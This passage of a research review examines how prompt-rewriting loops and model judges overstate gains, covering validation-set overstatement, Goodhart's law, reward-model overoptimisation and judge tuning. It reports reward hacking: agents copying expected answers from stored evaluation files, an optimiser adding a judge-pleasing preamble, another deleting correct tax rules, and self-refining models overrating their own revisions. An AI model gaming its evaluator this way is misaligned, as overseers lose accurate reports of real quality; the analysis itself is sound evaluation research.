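On TREC with 16 cases, the improvement measured on the validation sets was 38.8 points, about twice the real 19.2. Of the 19.6 points of overstatement, 14.1 came from inflation in the final prompt's score. The other 5.5 arose because the starting prompt happened to score below its true accuracy on those small sets. Since errors in either prompt's score can distort the measured gain, we need separate terms for overstatement of the gain and inflation of the final prompt's score.

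The real gain hardly depends on the size of the validation set, unlike in Hu and Tang's own TREC loops. This is partly because GEPA's budget covers both proposing rewrites and scoring them. With 256 validation cases, scoring used so much of the budget that GEPA had found only three versions after 1,000 outputs. The runs with 16 cases requested about ten times as many rewrites within the same budget. With a budget of 2,250 outputs, GEPA had 91 versions to choose from when it used 16 cases and nine when it used 256, and the real gains on TREC were 18.5 and 19.0 points respectively. More search seems to have made up for poorer measurement. However, the overstatement on 16 cases grew to 26.5 points, as expected when the winner is chosen from more versions.

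Hu and Tang's formula predicted only 14.1 points for that case. In the conditions where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was between 1.1 and 1.9 times the prediction, probably because GEPA keeps building new versions from those that did well on the same validation set. Starting GEPA from a strong prompt gave similar results to restarting the loop. With 16 cases, it reported improvements of 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real improvements were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

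This problem affects the validation score, which is the number a user sees when the optimiser finishes. It does not cast doubt on the improvements that Agrawal and colleagues published for GEPA, because they measured those on separate test cases.

MIPROv2 writes all its candidate instructions at the start, so Hu and Tang could give it nearly the same 16 candidates with a validation set of either 16 or 256 cases. On TREC, the larger set led to a better choice in all five runs. The returned instruction gained 11.4 held-out points with 256 cases and 5.8 with 16. Each of the 24 trials covered the whole validation set, so the larger set required sixteen times as many scored outputs. On Banking77, MIPROv2 with 16 cases reported a gain of 5.0 points but returned instructions that were 1.6 points worse than the original, with a standard error of 0.9.

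A small set also produces ties, because accuracy on 16 cases can take only 17 values. In three of the ten runs with 16 cases, between six and nine candidates shared the best score. MIPROv2 kept the first of them, which was the original instruction. The formula uses a normal distribution, which has no ties, and this may be why it predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points on TREC with 16 cases when the observed figure was 5.5.

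### With a model as judge

All the tasks in these experiments had exact answers, and the models ran with sampling turned off, but some noise still came from the runs themselves as well as from the choice of cases. On GSM8K, up to 9.8% of the original instruction's answers changed between right and wrong from one run to another, because the servers grouped requests differently and tiny numerical differences grew over a long solution. Sampling outputs and scoring them with a model adds more random error to every candidate's score, which raises $e$ and so increases the overstatement given by the formula.

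If the writing assistant's judge scored each draft without noise, $e$ on 16 requests would be about 0.21 instead of 0.29. The best of four rewrites would then bring a real gain of 0.25 points, and the recorded gain would be 0.13 points too high. With the judge's noise, the real gain is 0.22 points and the recorded gain is 0.21 points too high. The noise therefore distorts the assistant's record of its progress much more than it worsens the choice of rules.

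The source of the luck also determines how the assistant can detect it. If most of it comes from the drafts and the judge's scores, the assistant can write and score new drafts for the same 16 requests under the winning rules. With the variances used here, the second score would overstate the gain by only about 0.01 points. Repeating the test this way would be almost useless for the two classification tasks in Hu and Tang's loops, because the instruction gives nearly the same answers every time. The luck there comes from which cases were used, so only new cases can reveal it.

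## How rules drift toward what the evaluator rewards

Testing on new cases can expose a lucky score but not a consistent preference of the judge, because the preference affects the new scores too. Suppose the writing assistant's judge gives an extra half point to letters that thank the reader. A rewrite that adds "thank the reader for their patience" will gain that half point on the 16 old requests and on any number of new ones, whether or not the letters are better.

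### Why more data does not help

A judge's preference distorts the choice between candidate rewrites only if some satisfy it more than others. A rewrite's *appeal* is the extra score it earns from the judge's preferences. Let $q$ be the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and $b$ the standard deviation of their appeal, and assume for now that quality and appeal are independent and normally distributed.

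If the assistant tests every candidate on so many requests that random error disappears, each average score is exactly quality plus appeal. The real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is then

$$\frac{q^2}{q^2+b^2}$$

This is Hu and Tang's formula for $h$ with $b$ in place of the random error $e$. As the assistant adds requests, $e$ shrinks but $b$ stays the same. With $q = 0.3$ and $b = 0.4$, the real share is 0.09/0.25, or 36%, and more testing with the same judge will not raise it.

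With a limited number of requests, both errors count and the share is $q^2/(q^2+b^2+e^2)$. The table applies this formula to the best of four rewrites, using the earlier variances and assuming that the average rewrite has no effect.

| Requests | Real share, no preference | Real share, $b = 0.4$ | Real gain, no preference | Real gain, $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 51% | 27% | 0.22 | 0.16 |
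| 64 | 81% | 33% | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 256 | 94% | 35% | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 36% | 0.31 | 0.19 |

With unlimited requests and a judge that has this preference, the assistant would record a gain of 0.51 points, of which 0.19 would be real. If the office repeated the test on new letters, it would get 0.51 again.

Quality and appeal need not be independent. If their correlation is $\rho$, the real share becomes

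$$\frac{q^2+\rho\,q\,b}{q^2+b^2+2\rho\,q\,b}$$

When $\rho$ is below $-q/b$, the numerator is negative and choosing the highest score makes the letters worse on average. This can happen only if $b$ is larger than $q$. In the example the threshold is −0.75, a strong negative correlation. At −0.9, the highest-scoring of four rewrites scores 0.19 points higher, but its quality is 0.10 points lower. A positive correlation increases the real gain. At +0.5, the gain is 0.25 points, compared with 0.19 when quality and appeal are unrelated. For example, a judge's preference for short sentences may help if short sentences usually make the office's letters clearer.

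The balance can also change while the judge stays the same. Once the assistant has adopted the obvious improvements, the remaining rewrites differ less in quality but may differ just as much in appeal. If $q$ falls to 0.1 and $b$ stays at 0.4, only 6% of the winner's lead reflects better quality, and a correlation below −0.25 is enough to make selection harmful. A loop could therefore improve its rules for several rounds and then start to damage them while the score keeps rising.

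### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the four to language models and derives the same formula for the real share.

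When appeal is independent of quality, the formula describes the *regressional* form. The winner is worse than its score suggests, but higher-scoring candidates are still better on average, so selection wastes effort without doing harm.

In the *extremal* form, a relation that holds among ordinary outputs fails among unusual ones. Among letters of 50 to 200 words, the longer ones may really answer the request better. But if each round of rewriting adds length, the letters eventually reach 600 words, where more length only annoys the reader. In the formula, $\rho$ starts out positive and turns negative as the rules move away from their starting point.

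The *causal* form occurs when a feature correlates with quality but does not cause it. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so an evaluator may learn to reward length. A rule that asks for longer answers then makes them longer without making them more informative.

In the *adversarial* form, the system being tested manipulates the measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example involving 47 contract-analysis cases. Agents with access to the file system found stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers from them, passing all 47 cases. Without file access, agents given the same instructions passed 68.1%.

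The assumption of normal distributions also matters. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a weak version of the law. But if very large errors are much more common than very large differences in quality, score and quality are negatively correlated among the highest-scoring options. Rule rewrites could easily have errors of this kind. Suppose one rewrite in 100 adds a phrase that raises the judge's score by two points but makes the letters slightly worse. A loop that tests four rewrites a round for 25 rounds has a 63% chance of proposing at least one such rewrite, which it will almost certainly commit. Testing more candidates raises that chance.

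### Over-optimisation of trained evaluators

Gao and colleagues measured how far selection can go before it does harm. They studied *reward models*, which are evaluators trained on choices between pairs of outputs. Human choices were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they let one large reward model stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then had a language model write $n$ answers to a prompt and kept the answer that the small evaluator scored highest, with $n$ as large as 60,000. The true score of the chosen answers followed the curve

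$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the evaluator. True quality rises at first, peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Choosing among four answers gives a $d$ of only 0.8, and choosing among 60,000 gives 3.2. Independent normal errors cannot produce the fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of it to the extremal form.

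Evaluators trained on more comparisons gave better results and were harder to over-optimise. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, but training an evaluator four times on the same comparisons did not change it.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, an evaluator trained on $M$ comparisons can support a true gain of at most

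$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible responses, $p$ is the fraction of responses relevant to a given prompt, and $K$ limits how far optimisation may move the outputs, measured in the same way as $d^2$. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the most anyone can do with that information is pick the best of them. The best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. If $p$ is 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this limit by only 24%. When Aouad and colleagues trained evaluators of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter one, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the true gains.

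Both studies selected or trained for single outputs, and their evaluators learned the task from a known number of comparisons. The office's judge is a general model that learned about letters in other ways, so nobody can determine its $M$. But as in those studies, having the judge score more drafts adds no information about what the office's readers want, and beyond some point further search can only select for the judge's errors.

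### Preferences a rule can learn to satisfy

Recent evidence on what judges reward in self-rewriting systems comes largely from two sources. The first is Wahi's field report on systems that rewrote prompts for contract analysis, compliance review and code assessment. It is one author's account of private systems, all built on a single model family, with figures from single runs and mostly test sets of fewer than 20 cases. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with questions from Swiss law examinations.

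An evaluator's preference for longer answers is the easiest for a rule to satisfy. Elganayni and colleagues read the answers to the ten questions on which automatic prompt rewriting had raised the judges' scores most. Every improved answer was longer than the original. The judges sometimes remarked on the wordiness but took no points off for it, so nothing in the evaluation discouraged longer answers. This does not prove that length raised the scores, since the longer answers also contained more legal analysis.

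Judges also reward a polished style, even when it hides serious faults. In one of Wahi's cases, a program reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually make the program crash. The judge praised the conventional naming and gave 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave 1. In another case, the code contained passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge again gave 4 and described the error handling as defensive. Wahi chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how often such misjudgments occur. A rule such as "use conventional names and add comments" would earn points from this judge without making a program safer.

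Some judges look for set phrases. In Wahi's compliance tests, a judge compared an agent's explanation of a problem with a human reviewer's. One agent flagged the right clause and gave a valid reason, but failed because its explanation lacked a standard phrase.

A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Elganayni and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model judged the same systems. With the original prompt, the Qwen judge's scores on a 100-point scale were higher than the DeepSeek judge's by an average of 5.8 points for two Qwen models and 3.4 points for two OpenAI models. This difference is consistent with a family preference, but the gap was 5.6 points for one OpenAI model and 1.3 for the other, so four models are too few to establish that preference.

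### The favoured vocabulary and the wrong label

Wahi's optimiser found, without any hint, that the judge rewarded set phrases. It rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of the rewarded terms. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before, so the real share of the gain under the formula was zero.

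The 23.1% may have been too low, because the judge had been failing some correct explanations for their wording. In that case the preamble made the score a better estimate of how often the agent reasoned correctly, though the agent still did not improve. The size of the jump is also uncertain, because Wahi does not state how many cases the two percentages are based on. Only a set of 65 could produce both, and none of the listed test sets has 65 cases, so the figures before and after may come from different cases. Held-out cases would not have exposed the preamble if the same judge had scored them.

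Systematic error can also come from the labels used to score the agent. Wahi's system converted human reviewers' decisions into labels by looking for a particular piece of text in each record. If the text was missing, the system labelled the clause compliant, even when the reviewer had written that it broke the rules. One agreement lacked tax clauses that the law required, but the system labelled it compliant. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and was marked wrong. In response, the optimiser deleted the tax-compliance rules from the prompt, which made the agent match the labels more often but do its job worse.

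A wrong label in a one-off test makes one score wrong, but in a rewriting loop it can remove a correct rule, causing the system to fail on every future contract of that kind. Wahi concludes that such a loop optimises towards evaluator error instead of averaging it out. This is too strong for random error, but it fits both of these cases. Wahi tried to fix the judge's faults by rewriting its scoring instructions, mostly without success.

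### Models that revise to please themselves

Researchers had seen the same pattern two years earlier in *self-refinement*, where a language model criticises its own output and then revises it. These systems rewrite a single text and keep no rules, but they also use a model's scores to decide whether a revision is an improvement.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started from 23 college application essays. One copy of a model, the judge, scored each essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, and another copy revised it, repeating this five times. Three paid readers with humanities backgrounds scored each essay on the same criteria without seeing the earlier versions. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the readers', and in the last round the readers' scores fell while the judge's stayed high. This is *reward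 hacking*, in which a system raises its score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation.

A second GPT-3.5 judge that saw each essay by itself gave scores close to the readers', so the gap was not caused simply by using a model as the judge. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two copies to misread the criteria in the same way. The writing assistant's setup is safer because its judge sees only the request and the draft. But the rewriting model reads the judge's comments, so it can still learn what the judge scores highly and write that into the rules.

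In *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), six models revised their own work up to ten times, accepting a revision only when they scored it higher than the previous version. This is greedy acceptance applied to single texts. GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about mice that were no longer diabetic as saying that healthy rats had developed diabetes. Over two revisions it made small edits, such as changing "at this point" to "presently". Its own score rose from −11 to 0, the score for a perfect translation, while the human score stayed at −11.

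A graduate student checked 50 examples from the start and end of the process for three of the models and found no measurable improvement. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its last by 14.6. The figures were 9.6 and 17.6 for Gemini, and 19.6 and 21.9 for GPT-3.5. Some of this increase may be due to the winner's curse, which Xu and colleagues did not measure separately.

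Revision also brought real improvements. When asked to write a text that included about 30 given concepts, GPT-3.5 included them all about 2% of the time at first and about 20% after five rounds, although its own estimate of its progress rose faster. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 in Pan and colleagues' test, and the readers' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. These were the models of 2023 and 2024. Their successors may be less prone to the problem but are not immune, since Wahi's vocabulary case involved a frontier model family released in 2026.

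### Prompts tuned to one judge and scored by another

Tuning the rules to one judge and scoring the result with another can test for preferences specific to the first judge. Appeal that only the first judge recognises should disappear, but appeal that both recognise will remain, and the formula can't distinguish it from quality. If, in the earlier example, half of the variance in appeal comes from preferences that the two judges share, the winner will keep (0.09 + 0.08)/0.25, or 68%, of its lead under the second judge, although only 36% of the original lead is real.

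Elganayni and colleagues ran this test with a lenient judge, Qwen3-32B, and a strict one, DeepSeek-V3. Four models answered the examination questions, starting from a prompt that described how law students should approach them. In each of six rounds, the answering model studied its weaker answers and the judge's feedback, then edited the prompt. The system kept the version with the highest average score on 240 selection questions and finally tested it on 2,541 others. With that many questions, the random error in each final score is only about half a point. The table shows the gains over the original prompt, in points out of 100.

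| Answering model | Tuned to lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned to lenient, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by strict | Tuned to strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.5 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.7 | 12.1 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Every prompt tuned to one judge also raised the other judge's scores, so the gains did not come only from fitting one judge's preferences. Prompts tuned to the strict judge kept on average 73% of their gain under the lenient one. Prompts tuned to the lenient judge gained slightly more under the strict judge than under the lenient one, and for three of the four models the strict judge scored them higher than the prompts tuned to it.

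Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which led to general advice, such as identifying the type of question before choosing a structure. The strict judge mostly objected to content that should not have been there, which led to prohibitions and rules about particular cases. One prompt included a warning against straying from a named defamation article to two other articles of the criminal code. A rule like that may reflect the practice questions more than the judge.

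They recommend tuning to lenient judges, but the evidence for this is thin. The two judges are different models and differ in more than strictness. Each combination also had only one tuning run, so the standard errors do not include variation between runs. Tuning to the lowest of three judges' scores did not help. The model tuned this way gained 0.8 points on the combined score and 1.0 under the lenient judge, but lost 0.8 under the strict one.

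The study's only evidence of legal quality is the review of ten questions mentioned above, in which Elganayni and colleagues found the new answers more detailed and legally plausible. In one case, the original prompt had kept the model from the right answer by restricting which law it could apply. These improvements are probably real, but the ten questions were the ones with the largest gains and the researchers judged the answers themselves, so the review does not show how much of the average gain was real.

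### When tuning to a judge improves the answers

Better evidence comes from tasks where the judge chooses the prompt without seeing the right answers, and an exact check then measures the result. Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, did this for 16 sets of multiple-choice reasoning problems. Their system, PDO, has a language model compare two prompts' outputs on the same problem, uses the results to decide which prompts to compare next, and writes variations of the leading prompt. It then returns the prompt that beats the most others.

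PDO's prompts gave higher accuracy than no added prompt on 14 of the 16 tasks, averaged over ten runs. Many of the gains were only one or two percentage points, but accuracy rose from 76.6% to 94.2% at spotting who was lying and from 49.9% to 64.1% at tracking seven swapped objects. The judge had no access to the correct answers, so its preferences must have been related to quality.

On a task about geometric shapes, the judge picked the correct answer only 59% of the time when two prompts gave different answers. Accuracy still rose from 43.4% to 59.8%, which supports Mishler's argument that a weak evaluator can be useful on average. But a version of PDO that made its final choice with correct labels scored 11.4 points higher, so the judge's errors lowered accuracy. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picked the correct answer 87% of the time on the same task and led PDO to better prompts.

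The conditions here favour a high real share. PDO began with 20 varied prompts, so $q$ was probably large. Unlike a letter of condolence, each problem also had a right answer that the judge could try to work out, which limits how much attractive wording can influence the judge.

Wu and colleagues also tested PDO on open questions answered from web pages, using the same Llama model to guide the search and score the results. To check whether that model favoured prompts tuned to it, they had judges from other model families score the same answers against reference answers. On one set of questions, PDO outscored an earlier judge-guided method by 0.18 points out of 5 under the Llama judge, and by 0.09 to 0.20 points under four others. Ten students also compared the two methods' answers to 20 questions on which the Llama judge's scores differed, and on average 87% of them preferred the higher-scoring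 answer.

This is direct evidence that people can agree with a judge after a system has tuned its prompts to that judge. But it covers only 20 questions and compares two methods that both used a judge to choose their prompts. If both methods had learned to satisfy the same judge preference, the comparison would not show it. Wu and colleagues warn that PDO may favour a style the judge prefers over the true goal of the task.

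## What happens when the evaluator is rewritten too

If the office's judge gives extra points to letters that thank the reader, an obvious remedy is to rewrite the judge's instructions. This adds a second loop around the first, in which a person or a model looks at cases the judge scored badly, edits the judge's scoring prompt or *rubric* (the list of criteria it applies), and keeps the edit if the new scores fit some target better.

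A system may rewrite its evaluator to match scores that people have already given to a set of outputs. The scoring prompt is then also a set of rules, selected using the labelled outputs, and it can overfit to them. Other systems use no labels and select rubrics by a property they can measure themselves, such as how clearly a rubric separates one draft from another.

### Scores from two versions of a judge

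Suppose the assistant's letters averaged 6.8 in March. In April the office changed both the rules and the judge's prompt, and letters for the same 16 requests averaged 7.4. The office kept the March letters, so the old and new versions of the judge can each score both sets.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Letters under the old rules | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Letters under the new rules | 6.7 | 7.4 |

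Both judges score the new letters 0.1 points lower. The recorded gain of 0.6 comes entirely from the more generous judge:

$$7.4 - 6.8 = (7.5 - 6.8) + (7.4 - 7.5) = 0.7 - 0.1$$

The assistant's own records contain only the 6.8 and the 7.4, which come from different judges and different rules. They can't be used to compare the rules, which would require two scores from the same judge, or to compare the judges, which would require two scores under the same rules.

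The two judges may also rank the letters differently. If the new scoring prompt no longer rewards length and the new rules produce shorter letters, the old judge might score the new letters 0.3 lower than the old ones, while the new judge scores them 0.4 higher. Scoring the same letters with both judges reveals this difference but doesn't show which judge is right.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Nine models turned lists of facts into sentences, and some of the facts were deliberately altered to test whether the models would reproduce them less faithfully. Two judges scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 using the same prompt. Altering the facts lowered the faithfulness score by 0.05 points when Kimi K3 was the judge and by 0.18 when DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview was.

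### Six rounds of tuning a code judge

Wahi ran the second loop on a judge that rated 54 directories of code from 1 to 5. In each round, the loop compared the judge's ratings with reference labels, examined the mismatches and changed the judge's prompt. The table shows how many of the judge's ratings matched the labels exactly, and how far its ratings were from the labels on average.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Mean error |
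|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks in server code | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify the reasoning | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for a similar leak in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric did not help. The sixth round kept the rubric's wording and only reversed the order of the judge's answer, so that the explanation came before the score. A language model writes from left to right, so a score that comes first cannot depend on the explanation that follows it. Wahi concludes that a fixed output order always constrains a judge, while the advice in a rubric may not.

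The evidence for this is weak. Round 6 matched five more labels than round 5, but only three more than the starting prompt. Even if agreement changed on only those three directories, all three changes would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. The drop in mean error makes a real improvement more likely, but each figure comes from a single run.

The labels are also less reliable than they look, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the directories. The labels for the other 39 came from a model that Wahi had tuned until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. For most of the set, the loop was therefore measuring how well one model agreed with another. If both models overrate tidy-looking code, tuning one to match the other can preserve or strengthen the shared error.

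Wahi also reports that a prompt tuned on 15 directories matched the human labels for 80% of them, but matched only 51.9% of the labels for all 54. If these 15 are among the 54, the prompt matched 12 of them and 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, which is probably part of the explanation. But a model produced the labels outside the 15, so some of the drop may be due to the change of labeller.

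### How a judge without a rubric won

In an early prototype of this loop, one rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. With no criteria to apply, the judge wrote prose without the expected ratings. The program that read its answers filled in a 3 whenever it could not find a rating, so every directory got a 3. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the empty rubric as the best version, a mistake that only a human check caught.

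If the labels for four directories are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives 4, 4, 5 and 4, its mean absolute error is 1.25. Giving every directory a 3 lowers the error to 0.5, but a judge that always gives the same score is useless for choosing rules because the incumbent and candidate always tie.

A measure that corrects for chance agreement does not reward this behaviour. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRefine*, tuned judges of computer code at Meta using Scott's $\pi$:

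$$\pi = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the judge and the labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the two use each verdict. In one of their test sets, 72 of 85 code changes were good. A judge that passed everything would agree with 85% of the labels, but its $\pi$ would be −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Wahi's loop could also have avoided the problem by treating an unreadable answer as a failure.

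### When tuning improves the judge

Shahidi and colleagues got better results than Wahi from rewriting the content of a rubric. Their judge compared a coding agent's change with a reference solution, and the labels came from tests that the judge never saw. After each round, a model read the judge's mistakes and proposed edits to the rubric. Every new reason to fail a change had to come with a new reason to pass one, to keep the judge from just becoming harsher. On the 85 test cases, $\pi$ rose from 0.36 to 0.60. With the original rubric, even the pass mark that worked best on those cases would have reached only 0.42. The training set had 127 cases with fairly reliable labels, which may be why this loop found improvements that Wahi's did not.

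Tuning also improved judges of computer-generated images in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Kan and colleagues, 2026). With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, F1 for recognising unsafe images rose from 0.65 to 0.80. F1 for predicting people's ratings of images on a five-point scale rose only from 0.19 to 0.29, so the judge was still a poor guide to those ratings after tuning.

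Rewriting a judge's instructions cannot supply evidence that the judge does not have. When Shahidi and colleagues removed the reference solution, the tuned judge caught only 5 of 13 failures in the validation set. Two teams of engineers who reviewed similar changes without a reference solution also missed nearly all the failures.

A tuned judge can also go out of date. Shahidi and colleagues retuned the judge of an agent that speeds up existing code, labelling each change by whether it was merged or abandoned. They then scored the same stored changes with both versions of the judge.

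| Changes scored | Old judge correct | New judge correct | $\pi$, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 from the current workflow | 10 | 13 | 0.16 to 0.51 |
| 16 from older workflows | 12 | 8 | 0.50 to −0.02 |

The differences are only three or four verdicts each, so the figures are rough. Rescoring old outputs with a new judge makes the scores comparable, but here the new judge was right on only half of the older changes. An office that rescores its March letters should therefore keep the old judge's scores as well.

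Other reported gains are based on even fewer labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge whose agreement with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after tuning on 20 samples, but only 10 samples were left to check the result. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), about 50 revisions of a judge's prompt raised kappa, another chance-corrected measure, from 0.37 to 0.55. Kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs, so some of the smaller gains were probably luck. The researchers tested changes one at a time and rejected edits that gave the right verdict for the wrong reason.

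A judge's overall agreement can stay almost the same while its scoring of individual criteria changes a lot. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), adding five labelled examples per criterion raised the overall agreement of three of four small judges by 5 to 12 percentage points. The fourth judge's overall agreement hardly changed, but its agreement rose by 44 points on one criterion and fell by 30 on another. Rules that depended on the second criterion would then receive much less reliable scores.

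Changing the evaluator's model may help more than tuning its prompt. Kochelka and colleagues tuned their scoring prompt with DeepSeek on 540 outputs they had scored by hand. DeepSeek's agreement with the hand scores, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.56 on those outputs and 0.35 on 108 held-out ones. Kimi reached 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt.

### People change their criteria too

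Tuning an evaluator to human labels assumes that people applied the same standard throughout. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners build automatic checks for a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. The practitioners graded the model's outputs, and a tool called EvalGen searched for checks that matched their grades.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted their existing criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Two of the five at first rejected any answer containing an extracted item that was not a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most items were proper nouns. One of these two also twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not believe was bad, only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

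If the office manager grades 60 letters and relaxes a criterion halfway through, the labels contain two standards. No scoring prompt can match both, and tuning may produce a compromise, such as a rule tied to some accidental feature of the early letters. Regrading the first 30 letters at the end would reduce the problem.

Changing a criterion is not necessarily a mistake. As one participant put it, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." A rubric written before anyone has read many letters may be consistent but still leave out what the office cares about.

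### Rubrics that change with the system

A fixed rubric can also stop being useful because the system has improved. Once every letter puts the request in the first sentence, a criterion requiring this no longer distinguishes between drafts. Several groups therefore update the rubric along with the system it scores, which the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) calls rubric-model co-evolution. These methods train a model's weights instead of rewriting stored rules, but they also have to improve a system against a changing standard.

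In the method of Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, one model writes both the answers and a rubric for each question, while a smaller judge that never changes applies the rubric. Training alternates between the two tasks, with 50 steps on each. Most of a rubric's reward comes from how well it separates newer answers from older ones:

$$\text{reward} = \text{score of the later answer} - \text{score of the earlier answer}$$

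The method needs no human labels because it assumes that later answers are better. But if training had only made the answers longer, a criterion that favoured length would earn the same reward as one that detected real progress.

Tests from outside the training loop, most of them with exact answers, suggest that the model did improve. It averaged 69.3% over 12 tests with the co-evolving method, compared with 68.3% when Li and colleagues trained the rubric writer first and then froze it, and 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The one-point advantage over the frozen version is less certain, because other settings of the co-evolving method scored between 66.5% and 69.5%, a wider gap than the advantage itself.

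EvoLM's lead over its frozen version also depends on the choice of tests. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on eight of the 12 tests, and its figures for the earlier methods match those of Li and colleagues. On these eight, EvoLM averages 71.3% and the best method with fixed rubrics averages 71.1%. The frozen version averages 71.8% on the same tests. EvoLM's lead over the frozen version therefore comes from the four tests left out, mainly one on programming and one on open-ended writing.

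Chen and colleagues also found that updating the rubric on a fixed schedule did not keep it informative. When they alternated updates as EvoLM does, all answers to the same question received identical scores in 27% to 32% of groups during the first 800 steps, and in 44% by step 1,000. Their own method updates the rubric writer only when high, nearly identical scores persist, and trains it on cases where different answers received the same score. This method averaged 73.0% on the eight tests, compared with 71.3% when the updates followed a fixed schedule.

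*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a further weakness of rewarding a rubric for separating answers. A criterion met by a share $v$ of the answers earns a reward proportional to $v(1-v)$, which is zero when every answer meets it and greatest when half do. Swapping every yes and no leaves the reward unchanged, so "longer than 200 words" and "no longer than 200 words" earn the same reward. DynamicRubric therefore also rewards rubrics for reproducing the existing ranking of a fixed set of answers.

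Across six tests of agreement with known preferences, rewarding separation and using the ranked answers together gave an average accuracy of 58.1%, compared with 56.9% for rewarding separation alone and 52.7% for the ranked answers alone. Rewarding separation therefore did much less harm than it could have in theory, though the ranked answers still helped. In a second round of training, an updated rubric writer led to better answers than the first-round version on all four tests of open-ended writing. Another language model scored those tests, so the scores may reflect some of the same preferences that the rubrics had learned. The writing assistant could use the same safeguard by keeping a few old letters that the office has ranked and requiring every new version of the judge to reproduce that order.

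## Statistical tests for accepting a rewrite

Even with a fixed judge, the writing assistant has to decide how much higher a rewrite must score before it replaces the current rules. Greedy acceptance adopts any rewrite that scores higher, so it accepts a worthless one about half the time. Statistical tests require stronger evidence and so accept fewer bad rewrites, but experiments have given mixed results on whether they lead to better rules.

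### Wins and losses on the same cases

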